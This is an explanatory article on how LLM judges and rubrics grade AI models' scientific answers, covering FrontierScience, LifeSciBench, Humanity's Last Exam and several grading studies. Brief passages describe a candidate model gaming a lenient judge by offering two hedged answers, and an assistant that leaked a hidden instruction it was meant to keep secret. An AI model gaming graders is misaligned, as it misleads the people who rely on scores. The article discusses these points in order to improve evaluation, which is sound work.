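Two published judge prompts lead to different grades for an answer of 0.4 when the reference is 0.4167. The prompt from Chandak and colleagues allows a 1% tolerance, measured against the mean of the two numbers, so it rejects 0.4 but accepts 0.42, which is 0.8% off. The prompt that Wang and colleagues use for FrontierScience accepts numbers that agree after rounding to one decimal place (its example is 6.69 and 6.7), so it accepts 0.4. Read literally, this rule would also treat 0.04 and 0.01 as equal. A relative tolerance fails when the reference is zero, because any other number, however small, is then 200% off. Writing a tolerance into each question is safer than relying on one rule for the whole test.

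A tolerance can also hide a real error if a program applies it to the wrong quantity. Suppose a checker compares two formulas at α = 0.01 with a 1% tolerance. The reference gives −1.0042R, and −R(1 − 5α/12), which has a sign error, gives −0.9958R. The values differ by 0.8% of R, so the wrong formula passes. At α = 0.5, the formulas differ by 42% of R.

Graders need an explicit instruction for answers that offer two possibilities. Thakur and colleagues told their human graders to accept extra information unless it was incorrect or conflicted with the rest of the answer, which rules out the answer in the last row of the table. In their matching prompt, Chandak and colleagues allow a response to contain additional correct answers but also tell the judge not to assess correctness, so a hedged answer might be accepted. They didn't test whether a candidate could exploit this. A tester can prevent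 it by demanding a single final answer and telling the judge to fail any response that gives two incompatible ones.

Well-written questions prevent many of these disputes. Wang and colleagues asked their Olympiad authors to state sign conventions, define a variable for the requested quantity, and name the unit and its symbol. If the question asks for metres, a judge can accept 50 cm for 0.5 m and can reasonably read a bare "0.5" as metres, whereas "0.5" is incomplete if the question names no unit.

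Even with a reference, a judge has to recognize when two chemical names refer to the same compound. One FrontierScience reference is furan-2-carbaldehyde, which the answer key also gives in two text codes for molecular structure. "Furfural", the common name for this compound, is also correct. Furan-3-carbaldehyde is wrong because it is a different compound, though it has the same formula and molar mass. The question asks for five compounds, and an answer must match the reference on all five. If a judge recognizes each correct part 97% of the time, independently, it will accept a fully correct answer only 86% of the time.

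A rule-based checker is better than a judge for some of these answers. If the answer is a number, a formula or a structure code, a program can convert it and the reference to a standard form and compare them, using very little compute and giving the same result on every run. The program can't interpret a phrase like "from M₁, on the side away from M₂", and it may reject a correct answer because of its layout. A sensible compromise is to run the program first and send only the answers it rejects to a judge.

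### How well matching agrees with people

Chandak and colleagues first validated answer matching on the hardest level of MATH by comparing it with grades from the MATH-Verify program. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, used as a matcher, agreed with MATH-Verify at a Scott's pi of 0.97. DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 as a matcher but only 0.72 when it judged the same answers without a reference.

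Because no program could grade the worded answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two of the researchers graded about 800 responses on each test, from GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. They used web searches and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response and five minutes on each GPQA question with its four responses. On the questions left after filtering, the larger matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 came close to that level. Judges without a reference did much worse. When DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged this way, more than 80% of their errors were false positives.

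The study is slightly unfair to reference-free judges. The human graders could only compare each response with the reference, so if the reference was wrong and a judge accepted a correct answer, the study counted a false positive. Wrong references are unlikely to explain much of the gap. On MATH, where about half of the answers were correct, a pi of 0.72 means that the judge and the program disagreed on roughly 14% of all answers. It would be surprising if that many references were wrong in such a heavily used test.

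The choice of matcher makes little difference among recent models. Chandak and colleagues ranked the candidate models using DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B as matchers and found no significant differences between the rankings. Switching from multiple choice to matching did change several candidates' ranks significantly. With Llama 4 Scout as the matcher, the free-answer test cost less in total than multiple choice.

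Matchers can be too strict as well as too lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with human ones on legal questions that had official answers. The judge wrongly accepted 0.9% of all responses and wrongly rejected 10.8%, so it passed 62.1% of them, while the human raters passed 72.0%. Its specificity was 97% and its sensitivity 85%. Some of the answers it rejected agreed with the official one but gave less detail, which the human raters had allowed. A tester can reduce such errors by deciding in advance how much detail an answer needs and telling the judge.

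### Why judging without a reference is harder

In the nitrogen question from the previous section, Gemma left out the surroundings and got about 2.9 J/K instead of 0. A judge with the reference only has to compare the two numbers, but without it the judge has to solve the problem, and if it also leaves out the surroundings, it will mark the wrong answer correct. Shared mistakes like this are probably one reason most errors in grading without a reference are false positives.

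*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked reference answers, spending about an hour on each question and its answer, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered every question, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then judged the remaining responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with an expert's. Because the judges had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how closely three of the judges agreed with the human verdicts, measured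 by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

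On questions they had got wrong, the judges graded not much better than chance without an expert's reference. With a reference, even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen graded better than GPT-4o did without one. Kappa depends on the share of correct answers, which differs between the two groups of questions, so comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons down a column. GPT-4o's 0.81 therefore doesn't show that it grades best on questions it got wrong. The judges are old models and the subject is finance, but newer models face the same difficulty on questions they still can't solve.

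Asking a judge to write its own solution first is a common remedy, and it cut GPT-4's failures in the early MT-Bench trials. But a wrong solution gives the judge a wrong standard. The table shows that on the questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, using its own solution as a reference didn't help.

The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa across all five judges was 0.69 with experts' references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, a difference within the margin of error. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a reference edited to contain a mistake. If expert time is short, a model can therefore draft the references and experts can just check them. The model should preferably not be the judge, because a judge favours its own answers more when it also wrote the references.

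Without a reference, a tester should at least have the judge answer a sample of the questions and have an expert grade its answers. If the judge solves nearly all of them, its verdicts on the remaining questions may be good enough. If it solves half, about half of its verdicts will be on questions it can't solve, and evidence from Krumdick and colleagues suggests that those verdicts are worth very little.

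### What a judge needs to see or look up

A reference answer helps a judge when a question has one answer but can mislead it when many answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what three judges saw on seven public benchmarks. On a benchmark for checking whether claims are faithful to a source document, the judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565–0.587 without the document and 0.775–0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it did far worse without the document than the cheapest did with it.

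A reference improved the judging of single-answer questions but not of news summaries, where a correct reference summary was no better than having none. Giving the judge both the reference summary and the source article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article alone. A good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out, and a judge may mistake these for errors. Kumar and colleagues work for a company, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set in advance, so their measurements deserve more weight than their theory.

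When a scientific answer depends on a particular paper or dataset, the judge should have the relevant passage, but it rarely needs the whole document. Given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered its performance by 2 to 5 percentage points. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint also reduced false alarms.

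Sometimes nobody knows in advance what evidence a judge will need. It might have to check a drug dose against current prescribing information, or run code to see what it does. A survey by You and colleagues covers judges that can search, run programs and revise a verdict as evidence comes in. They compared five such systems on three benchmarks and found uneven gains over ordinary judges. Those benchmarks mostly test preferences, so the results are weak evidence of how well these judges find missing facts. These abilities are unnecessary for grading a short answer against a sound reference, but they are more useful for checking the references themselves.

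### Wrong reference answers

A judge that only checks whether an answer matches the reference can't detect a wrong reference. Suppose 15% of a test's references are wrong and candidates almost never make the same mistakes. A perfect candidate then scores 85%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores about 68%. The judge may still agree very closely with human graders, because they are using the same wrong references.

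The best-documented case of wrong reference answers is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a 2,500-question benchmark introduced as a test at the frontier of expert knowledge. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds research agents, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them (±3.7 points). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

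The exam's organizers responded by running their own checks and revising their paper. They put the rate at 18% for a similar set of questions, and at 25% under conditions closer to FutureHouse's. These figures measure disagreement with experts or with the literature, which doesn't always prove an error. Even the lowest figure is far too high for a test on which developers compete for a few points.

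The organizers probably made the problem worse by keeping only questions that leading models failed, because a question with a wrong reference almost always passes that filter. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have wrong references and that the models solve 80% of the other 95. The filter removes 76 sound questions and leaves 19, along with the 5 bad ones, so the share of wrong references rises from 5% to 21%.

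*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later audited all 2,500 questions in the exam. Outside experts checked the questions, several models attempted each one up to eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers, since a revision could also fix an ambiguous question or a faulty worked solution. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. Part of that gain may come from the audit method, because the experts considered the models' own answers as part of the evidence.

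In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely examined 99 of the exam's multi-step physics questions and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, a problem about metal fatigue required choosing a maximum number of load cycles. The reference used 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, so a candidate who chose it could reason perfectly and still be marked wrong.

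Reference answers produced by running code can also be flawed. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, reviewed 205 data-analysis tasks from the biology benchmark BixBench. Some questions left unclear which denominator to use, or whether to combine two sets or take their overlap. Some results depended on the database version. For other tasks, the official notebook reproduced the stored answer but didn't answer the question as written.

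A wrong reference also makes judges more likely to report errors in sound reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues took 50 sound solutions and told seven judges that a different, wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of solutions in which the judges reported an error rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the new cases they blamed a correct step in the middle of the working. Some judges in the finance study overruled a false reference and accepted the correct answer, but a judge that is allowed to overrule the key is again judging without a reference. It is better to have the judge grade strictly against the key and report its doubts separately.

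Testers can find many bad reference answers before they publish a score. Zhai and colleagues found a strong link between the models' confidence and errors in the question or answer. Experts should first check questions where several strong models from different developers agree on an answer that contradicts the reference. They should also check some questions where the models agree with the reference, because models can share a misconception with the person who wrote it.

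*ATLAS* (2025), a set of about 800 expert-written science problems, uses a difficulty filter like the exam's but adds more review afterwards. It keeps a problem only if leading models solve it in at most four of ten attempts. Three anonymous specialists then check the problem, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. Finally, a language model breaks the expert's answer into parts, checks the science and rewrites the answer to make it easier to grade. In one example, this step changed the explanation for a fading colour from hydrolysis to solvent extraction. Such edits can introduce errors as well as remove them, so an expert should approve each one.

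### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Even with a perfect key and a perfect matcher, answer matching grades only the final answer. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to 79 of the exam's physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, after correcting the references. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained a false step. Showing judges the correct answer raised their error detection rate by 30 percentage points on solutions with a wrong final answer, but brought no measurable improvement on these 24. Answer matching gives full marks to all 24, and to any solution that reaches the right number from memory, by luck or through two errors that cancel.

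## Grading a long answer against a rubric

With a rubric, the judge makes many small checks instead of one large one, so it can give points for the reasoning as well as the final answer. Rubrics take experts a long time to write, and a bad rubric leads to wrong grades for every candidate, however accurate the judge is.

### Writing and applying a rubric

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Write a full solution, including its assumptions.
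2. Break it into criteria that a reader can mark as met or unmet from the answer alone.
3. Assign points by importance, and set the pass threshold before looking at any model's scores.
4. Have other experts check the solution and grade a few sample answers, then reword or drop the criteria on which they disagree.
5. Give the judge the question, the answer and the rubric, and ask for a verdict and a short reason for each criterion.
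6. Have a program add up the points and apply the threshold.

Suppose the question is how much height a satellite loses to air drag in one orbit, and what the calculation assumes about the air. The satellite has a mass m of 500 kg, a cross-section A of 2 m² and a drag coefficient C of 2.2. It circles at a distance r of 6,771 km from the Earth's centre, where the air density ρ is 3 × 10⁻¹² kg/m³. Its orbital energy is −GMm/2r, where G is the gravitational constant and M the Earth's mass. The drag force is ½ρCAv², with v² = GM/r, and over one orbit of length 2πr it removes an energy of πρCAGM. Setting this equal to the change in orbital energy, GMmΔr/2r², gives Δr = 2πρCAr²/m, or about 7.6 m. A 10-point rubric for this solution might be:

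| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the orbital energy as −GMm/2r | 2 |
| Gives the drag force as ½ρCAv² | 2 |
| Multiplies the drag force by the length of the orbit to get the energy lost | 2 |
| Sets the energy lost equal to the change in orbital energy | 2 |
| Gives a height loss between 7.5 and 7.7 m | 1 |
| States that the air density stays constant over the orbit | 1 |

Liu, Ho and colleagues told the rubric writers for *LifeSciBench* to limit each criterion to a single claim, calculation or decision, to make sure it could be judged from the response alone, and to avoid counting the same requirement twice. Even published rubrics contain vague criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected expert-checked criteria from four benchmarks and discarded about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One example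 is a criterion that requires "the most up-to-date information" in a task that specifies no source or date.

### FrontierScience and LifeSciBench

FrontierScience, the source of the short-answer problems in the previous section, also has a Research set of long questions. According to Wang and colleagues, each represents a subproblem from real research that should take a scientist at least three to five hours. Forty-five scientists wrote more than 200 questions, and at least two other experts reviewed each one. The published set has 60 questions, 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology. Every question has a 10-point rubric, and an answer that earns at least 7 points counts as a success. In a question about waves in a magnetized plasma, for example, deriving the condition under which a wave becomes unstable earns 1.5 points, and recognizing the sign that indicates instability earns half a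 point.

The judge is GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. It receives the question, the answer and the whole rubric, with instructions to discuss each item and then return one total, such as 2.5 or 8. The instructions also require it to follow the rubric even if the rubric seems wrong. This stops the judge from replacing the experts' standard with its own, but a correct answer loses points when it conflicts with a faulty criterion.

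Wang and colleagues averaged the results over 30 independent trials. At launch in December 2025, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 tied for first place at 25%. GPT-5.2's score rose from 18% to 25% with more reasoning effort. Repeating the trials reduces the effect of luck in individual answers, but not the uncertainty from having only 60 questions. With that few, a 25% success rate can have a standard error of up to 5.6 points.

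LifeSciBench, which OpenAI released in June 2026, is much larger, with 750 tasks from 173 scientists with industry experience and 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. More than half of the tasks include files, such as images, sequencing data or spreadsheets. The judge evaluates each criterion independently, and an answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the task's points. Liu and colleagues describe a spot check of the judge against expert graders but give no figures from it.

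### Score and pass rate

Liu and colleagues report both the average share of points earned (the score), with every task weighted equally, and the share of tasks passed (the pass rate). The launch figures were:

| Model | Score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

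GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model, scored 1.4 times as high as Grok 4.3 but passed 2.8 times as often. On 109 tasks, about 14% of the benchmark, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half of the points but passed less than 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that in such cases a model may have missed a constraint, used the wrong evidence or left a calculation unfinished.

The average score and the pass rate can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model earns 65% of the points on each of ten tasks, and another earns 100% on four tasks and 25% on six. The first has the higher average score, 0.65 against 0.55, but it passes none while the second passes 40%. The pass rate is more useful if an incomplete answer has no value, and the average score is more useful if a scientist will finish the work or developers want to track gradual progress.

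Newer LifeSciBench results show why a report should name its measure. In September 2026, OpenAI gave 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without saying whether these were scores or pass rates. GPT-6 Astra is less than three points ahead of GPT-Rosalind's launch result if they are scores, but 24 points ahead if they are pass rates. OpenAI also calls the question set "LifeSciBench Gold v1" in a footnote, so it may differ from the set used at launch.

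A pass doesn't guarantee a usable answer, because points for easy parts can make up for a fatal mistake. One LifeSciBench task asks for a plan to join three pieces of DNA and insert them into a larger molecule. The pieces join correctly only if their short single-stranded ends match. The criteria for the two junctions between the pieces account for 29 of the rubric's 100 points. A plan that gets only these junctions wrong still earns 71 points and passes, although the pieces would not join as intended. A rubric writer can prevent this by marking a few criteria as essential and failing any answer that misses one, whatever its total.

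### Judge error near the threshold

With a pass threshold, a small grading error can change the verdict. Suppose the judge's totals are right on average but have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. An answer that deserves 6.5 points passes a threshold of 7 if the error is at least +0.5, which happens about 31% of the time. In general, an answer that deserves t points passes with probability 1 − Φ((7 − t)/s), where s is the standard deviation of the error and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

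| Points deserved | Probability of a pass |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 6.5 | 31% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 7.5 | 69% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 9 | 98% |

An error of this size is realistic. If a rubric has ten one-point criteria and the judge gets each one wrong 11% of the time, independently, the standard deviation of the total is about 1 point. If the judge also rounds the total to the nearest half point, a score of 6.75 or more becomes at least 7, so the answer worth 6.5 passes 40% of the time.

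These errors don't necessarily cancel across a benchmark. Suppose that of 100 answers, 50 deserve 5 points, 30 deserve 6.5 and 20 deserve 8. The correct pass rate is 20%, but the judge's expected pass rate is 27%, because it wrongly passes about ten weaker answers and wrongly fails three good ones. The average score stays correct at 6.05. A noisy judge with no overall bias can therefore inflate the pass rate of a model that often comes close to the threshold.

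Running more trials, as Wang and colleagues did, doesn't remove this inflation, because each trial applies the threshold to a single judged total. It is better to grade the same answer several times and average the totals before applying the threshold. With four independent gradings, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.5, and the answer worth 6.5 passes 16% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. When Peng and colleagues had judges vote on individual criteria, most of the improvement came within three to five votes.

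FrontierScience instructed its writers to keep the difference between human and model grading within half a point overall. If the judge met that standard on every answer, only answers worth between 6.5 and 7.5 points could be wrongly passed or failed. Recalculating the pass rate with thresholds of 6 and 8 points shows how much the choice of threshold matters. If the ranking of the models changes, the benchmark can't show which is better.

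### One prompt for the whole rubric or one per criterion

The FrontierScience design needs one judge call per answer. Judging each LifeSciBench criterion in a separate call would take 19,020 calls for one run of the benchmark, compared with 750 if each call covered a whole rubric. The extra calls are worthwhile only if they make the grades more accurate, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

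Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of using a judge model:

- *Single rubric:* the judge sees the whole rubric and returns one score.
- *List of items:* the judge checks each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
- *Criteria decomposition:* a model splits a general grading scale into smaller weighted criteria before the judge uses it.
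- *Metaprompting:* a model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- *Prompt optimization:* a program called DSPy repeatedly adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on artificial examples.

They tested these methods on four sets of answers that experts had graded: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 long answers about biology techniques (BioTAQ), and 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA). The judges were five non-reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic. BioTAQ and TwistDNA are the closest to scientific grading. The table shows the average difference between the judge's score and the experts', as a percentage of the scale.

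| Judge | BioTAQ, single rubric | BioTAQ, list of items | TwistDNA, single rubric | TwistDNA, list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

On BioTAQ, the two larger judges did slightly better with the whole rubric, and the three smaller ones did better with one item at a time. The set has just 48 answers, all from one weak model, so only Claude 3.5 Haiku's difference is large compared with the uncertainty. On TwistDNA, the single rubric had the lower error for every judge.

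The more elaborate methods mostly did worse. Decomposition increased the error on the essays and the harmful requests, the two sets where the researchers tried it. Metaprompting made little difference for most judges on the essays, but on the harmful requests it produced errors of 44% to 52%, compared with 10% to 15% for the single rubric. Prompt optimization raised GPT-4.1's error on the harmful requests from 10% to 47% but barely affected some other judges. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimized prompts fitted the artificial examples too closely.

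The paper recommends the single rubric as the default and reports that it reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. The baseline judges were weaker models that also used a single rubric, so the reduction mainly shows the benefit of a better judge rather than of the single rubric. The comparison between methods in the table is more relevant. Decomposition did poorly there, but a model invented its criteria from a general scale, so the result doesn't count against criteria written by experts.

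Peng and colleagues tested the individual verdicts instead of the totals. For each of 2,458 cases, two groups of people independently labelled whether an AI agent's output met one criterion, and the researchers settled the disagreements. The outputs were research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words) and logs of coding agents averaging about 49,400. The best judge on the reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and the best on the logs, GPT-5.4, reached 89.4%. The two human groups had similar averages, 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the logs.

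Six of the judges then graded a fifth of the cases with several criteria in the same call. For the research reports, accuracy changed little, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. For the coding logs, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points. The evidence in a coding log can be spread over dozens of actions, so the judge has to search a very long text for several things at once.

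A scientific explanation of a few pages resembles the research reports more than the coding logs, so a single call covering all the criteria will often be good enough. But the judge should still return a separate verdict for each criterion, and a program should add them up. The tester can then see which criteria cause the failures and compare the judge's verdicts with those of experts. For very long answers or small judge models, a separate call for each criterion is safer. A tester can decide between the two methods by grading about 50 answers both ways and checking the disagreements by hand.

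Wording affects individual verdicts too. Peng and colleagues found that judges erred mainly by accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion or by adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. An instruction to demand explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on the coding logs by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. GPT-5.4 was too strict on coding logs but too permissive on research reports. A prompt that works for one judge and subject therefore needs to be tested again when either changes.

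### Binary and graded points

FrontierScience uses both binary criteria, which are either met or unmet, and graded ones, which allow partial credit. The question about phthalocyanines, a class of dye molecules, in OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) has three levels for each item. On one item, an answer earns a full point if it explains what the molecules' magnetic resonance signals show about their electronic structure, half a point if it only identifies the basic pattern, and nothing if it gets the interpretation wrong.

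Partial credit makes the judge's task harder. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B as a grader of school science answers, with two, three or five possible labels. Accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. The judge tended to be too generous, and it most often confused "correct" with "partially correct", a distinction that a graded rubric depends on. The five labels are categories such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant", not steps on a scale, so the drop doesn't show exactly how a judge would handle 0, 0.5 and 1 point.

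A writer can usually get the same detail by splitting a graded criterion into binary ones. The magnetic resonance item could become half a point for identifying the pattern and half a point for connecting it to the electronic structure. Some FrontierScience criteria are already split this way. In a question about a conducting polymer, an answer gets half a point for attributing a low energy level to the molecule's carbonyl groups and half a point for naming both effects by which those groups lower it. Graded points are still useful for qualities that come in degrees, such as how well an experimental plan controls for confounding factors, but the writer then has to describe each level and give the judge examples of it.

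### Deductions and carried errors

If a rubric only adds points, a candidate can gain by listing everything that might be relevant. Deductions discourage this. Liu and colleagues allow criteria that penalize a response, though all the sample rubrics in their paper only add points. Wang and colleagues ask writers to phrase each criterion affirmatively, which makes it easier for the judge to look for evidence.

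Checking that something is absent is harder than checking that it is present. In an example that Peng and colleagues adapted from a real case, an AI assistant had to keep a hidden instruction secret. It correctly refused to reveal a password-like key but quoted the hidden instruction as its reason. The judge noticed the refusal and wrongly marked the criterion as met. Even a blank answer meets a criterion like "avoids claiming X", so it is better to subtract points for a specific false claim, exclude deductions from the maximum, and set the lowest possible total at zero. If a candidate has already lost points for a missing step, the same mistake shouldn't also trigger a deduction unless the rubric writer intends it to count twice.

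Rubrics can also penalize one mistake several times without using deductions. Suppose a candidate leaves out the ½ in the satellite's drag force but does everything else correctly, getting 15.2 m instead of 7.6 m. Under the rubric above, it loses 2 points for the drag force and 1 for the final number, and it passes with 7. If the criteria instead required the correct formulas for the energy lost and the change in height, it would lose another 4 points and end up with 3. In the DNA task, a candidate that chooses the wrong junction between the first two pieces loses 14.5 points across three criteria, because two primer sequences depend on that junction.

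Teachers often give credit for later steps that follow correctly from an earlier error, and a rubric can do the same by describing the method instead of the expected value. The judge then has to work out what the later steps should give given the error, which is harder than looking for a known formula. Giving this credit is also a poor choice if the mistake makes the rest of the problem easier, or if the user needs a correct result and not just evidence of understanding. Wang and colleagues ask for independent criteria and Liu and colleagues for non-redundant ones, but neither rule fully solves the problem, because steps in scientific reasoning depend on one another.

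### How rubrics fail

A rubric can reward a model for mentioning a fact when the question was meant to test whether the model could work it out. In the satellite example, a model gets 2 points for remembering the formula for orbital energy, even if it doesn't use the formula. Many LifeSciBench criteria begin with "identifies", and a lucky guess may meet some of them. The designers mainly address this by writing tasks that can't be answered from memory. Liu and colleagues had reviewers check that each task required several steps of reasoning, and many tasks depend on data in the attached files. Wang and colleagues give points for intermediate steps as well as the final answer. A rubric writer can go further by requiring the reason and the conclusion in the same criterion, as in "concludes that the wave is unstable because the imaginary part is negative", though this makes the criterion less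 simple.

The opposite failure is to deny points to a sound solution that the rubric's author didn't foresee. The satellite problem can also be solved with angular momentum. Drag exerts a torque that reduces the satellite's angular momentum, and the height loss again comes out as 2πρCAr²/m. This solution never mentions orbital energy, so it earns 4 points out of 10 and fails even though its final answer is correct. The same risk exists in a LifeSciBench task that asks for a critique of a DNA analysis. The rubric gives 10 of its 68 points for recommending a particular method of quality control and 12 for checking a particular column in a data file. An answer that earned all the other points but handled these two steps in a different, equally valid way would get 68% and fail.

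LifeSciBench and FrontierScience both rely on expert review to catch rubrics that would penalize a valid alternative solution. LifeSciBench required either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among experts in the field. But experts can agree on one good solution when others exist, and FrontierScience's judge isn't allowed to depart from the rubric. A rubric writer can reduce the risk by asking reviewers to solve the problem before they see the author's solution, and by adding a separate set of criteria for each valid approach. The judge can also flag answers that reach the correct result but score low, so that an expert can read them.

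Criteria sometimes require things that the question didn't ask for. Liu and colleagues told reviewers to look for such criteria, but they also left questions somewhat open on purpose, to test whether a model knows how much detail to give. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) defends this choice by arguing that an answer may be incomplete if it fails to raise an important point unprompted. But it is hard to decide what a reasonable expert would include. One task asks for the "1–2 most promising" targeted therapies for a patient with cervical cancer, with statistics for the recommended targets. The rubric gives points for five targets, and 3 more for a comment on a different type of treatment. If the statistics for each target are worth the same, the rubric totals 100 points. A response that follows the instructions, recommends the task author's two preferred targets and makes no mistakes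 gets exactly 70. If it recommends only one of them, as the question allows, it gets 50 and fails.

Reviewers can find criteria that the question doesn't ask for by pointing to the words in the question that call for each rubric item. If no words do, the writer should change the question or drop the criterion. Questions with exact answers should also state a tolerance and format, which makes it easier to tell small differences in calculation or format from real errors. GPT-Rosalind passed only 14.8% of LifeSciBench's numeric tasks, and OpenAI says that stricter grading may explain some of the gap, since such differences can push a response below the threshold.

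How designers choose questions can also distort a comparison, even if every rubric is perfect. While building FrontierScience, Wang and colleagues tested draft questions on OpenAI's internal models and discarded or changed those on which a model scored highly. They expect the benchmark to be biased against OpenAI's models as a result. Suppose two equally good models each pass 40 of 100 questions, including 25 that both pass. If the designers remove every question the first model passes, it scores 0% on the remaining 60, while the second passes 15, or 25%. The real effect is smaller, because models don't give the same answer every time and not all the models in the final comparison were used for filtering.

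Acknowledging the bias doesn't show how large it is. There may also be a second bias, because GPT-5 grades all the answers and may give higher scores to those from its own model family. Filtering also tends to keep questions with faulty rubrics, just as it kept wrong reference answers in *Humanity's Last Exam*. A fairer method is to select questions by how hard they are for people, or to filter them with models from several developers and then test the final set on models that weren't used to select it.

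## Grading derivations and proofs step by step

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, but a derivation or proof also depends on how its steps follow from one another, and one false step can undermine everything that relies on it. To grade the reasoning, a judge has to find the first invalid step, work out which later steps depend on it, and decide how much credit the rest deserves. Researchers have studied this mostly in competition mathematics, where official solutions and marking schemes exist.

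### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a uniform disc of mass m and radius R rolls down a slope from rest without slipping, and the question asks for its speed v after it has dropped a height h. A candidate answers in six steps:

| Step | Candidate's claim | Correct if the earlier steps are? | Free of any earlier error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The potential energy lost, mgh, equals the kinetic energy gained | Yes | Yes |
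| 2 | The kinetic energy is ½mv² + Iω² | No, the second term should be ½Iω² | Yes |
| 3 | The moment of inertia I is ¼mR² | No, that is the value for a disc spinning about its diameter; a rolling disc has ½mR² | Yes |
| 4 | The disc doesn't slip, so ω = v/R | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | mgh = ½mv² + ¼mv² = ¾mv² | Yes | No, it uses steps 2 and 3 |
| 6 | v = √(4gh/3) | Yes | No, it uses step 5 |

The first error doubles the rotational energy and the second halves it, so the final formula is correct. Answer matching gives the candidate full marks.

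The score depends on the rubric's criteria. If the rubric gives 2 points each for energy conservation, the rotational energy formula, the moment of inertia, the no-slip condition and the final speed, the candidate gets 6 out of 10 and fails at a threshold of 7. If the rubric's writer replaces the rotational energy and moment of inertia criteria with 4 points for a total kinetic energy of ¾mv², the same answer gets 10 out of 10.

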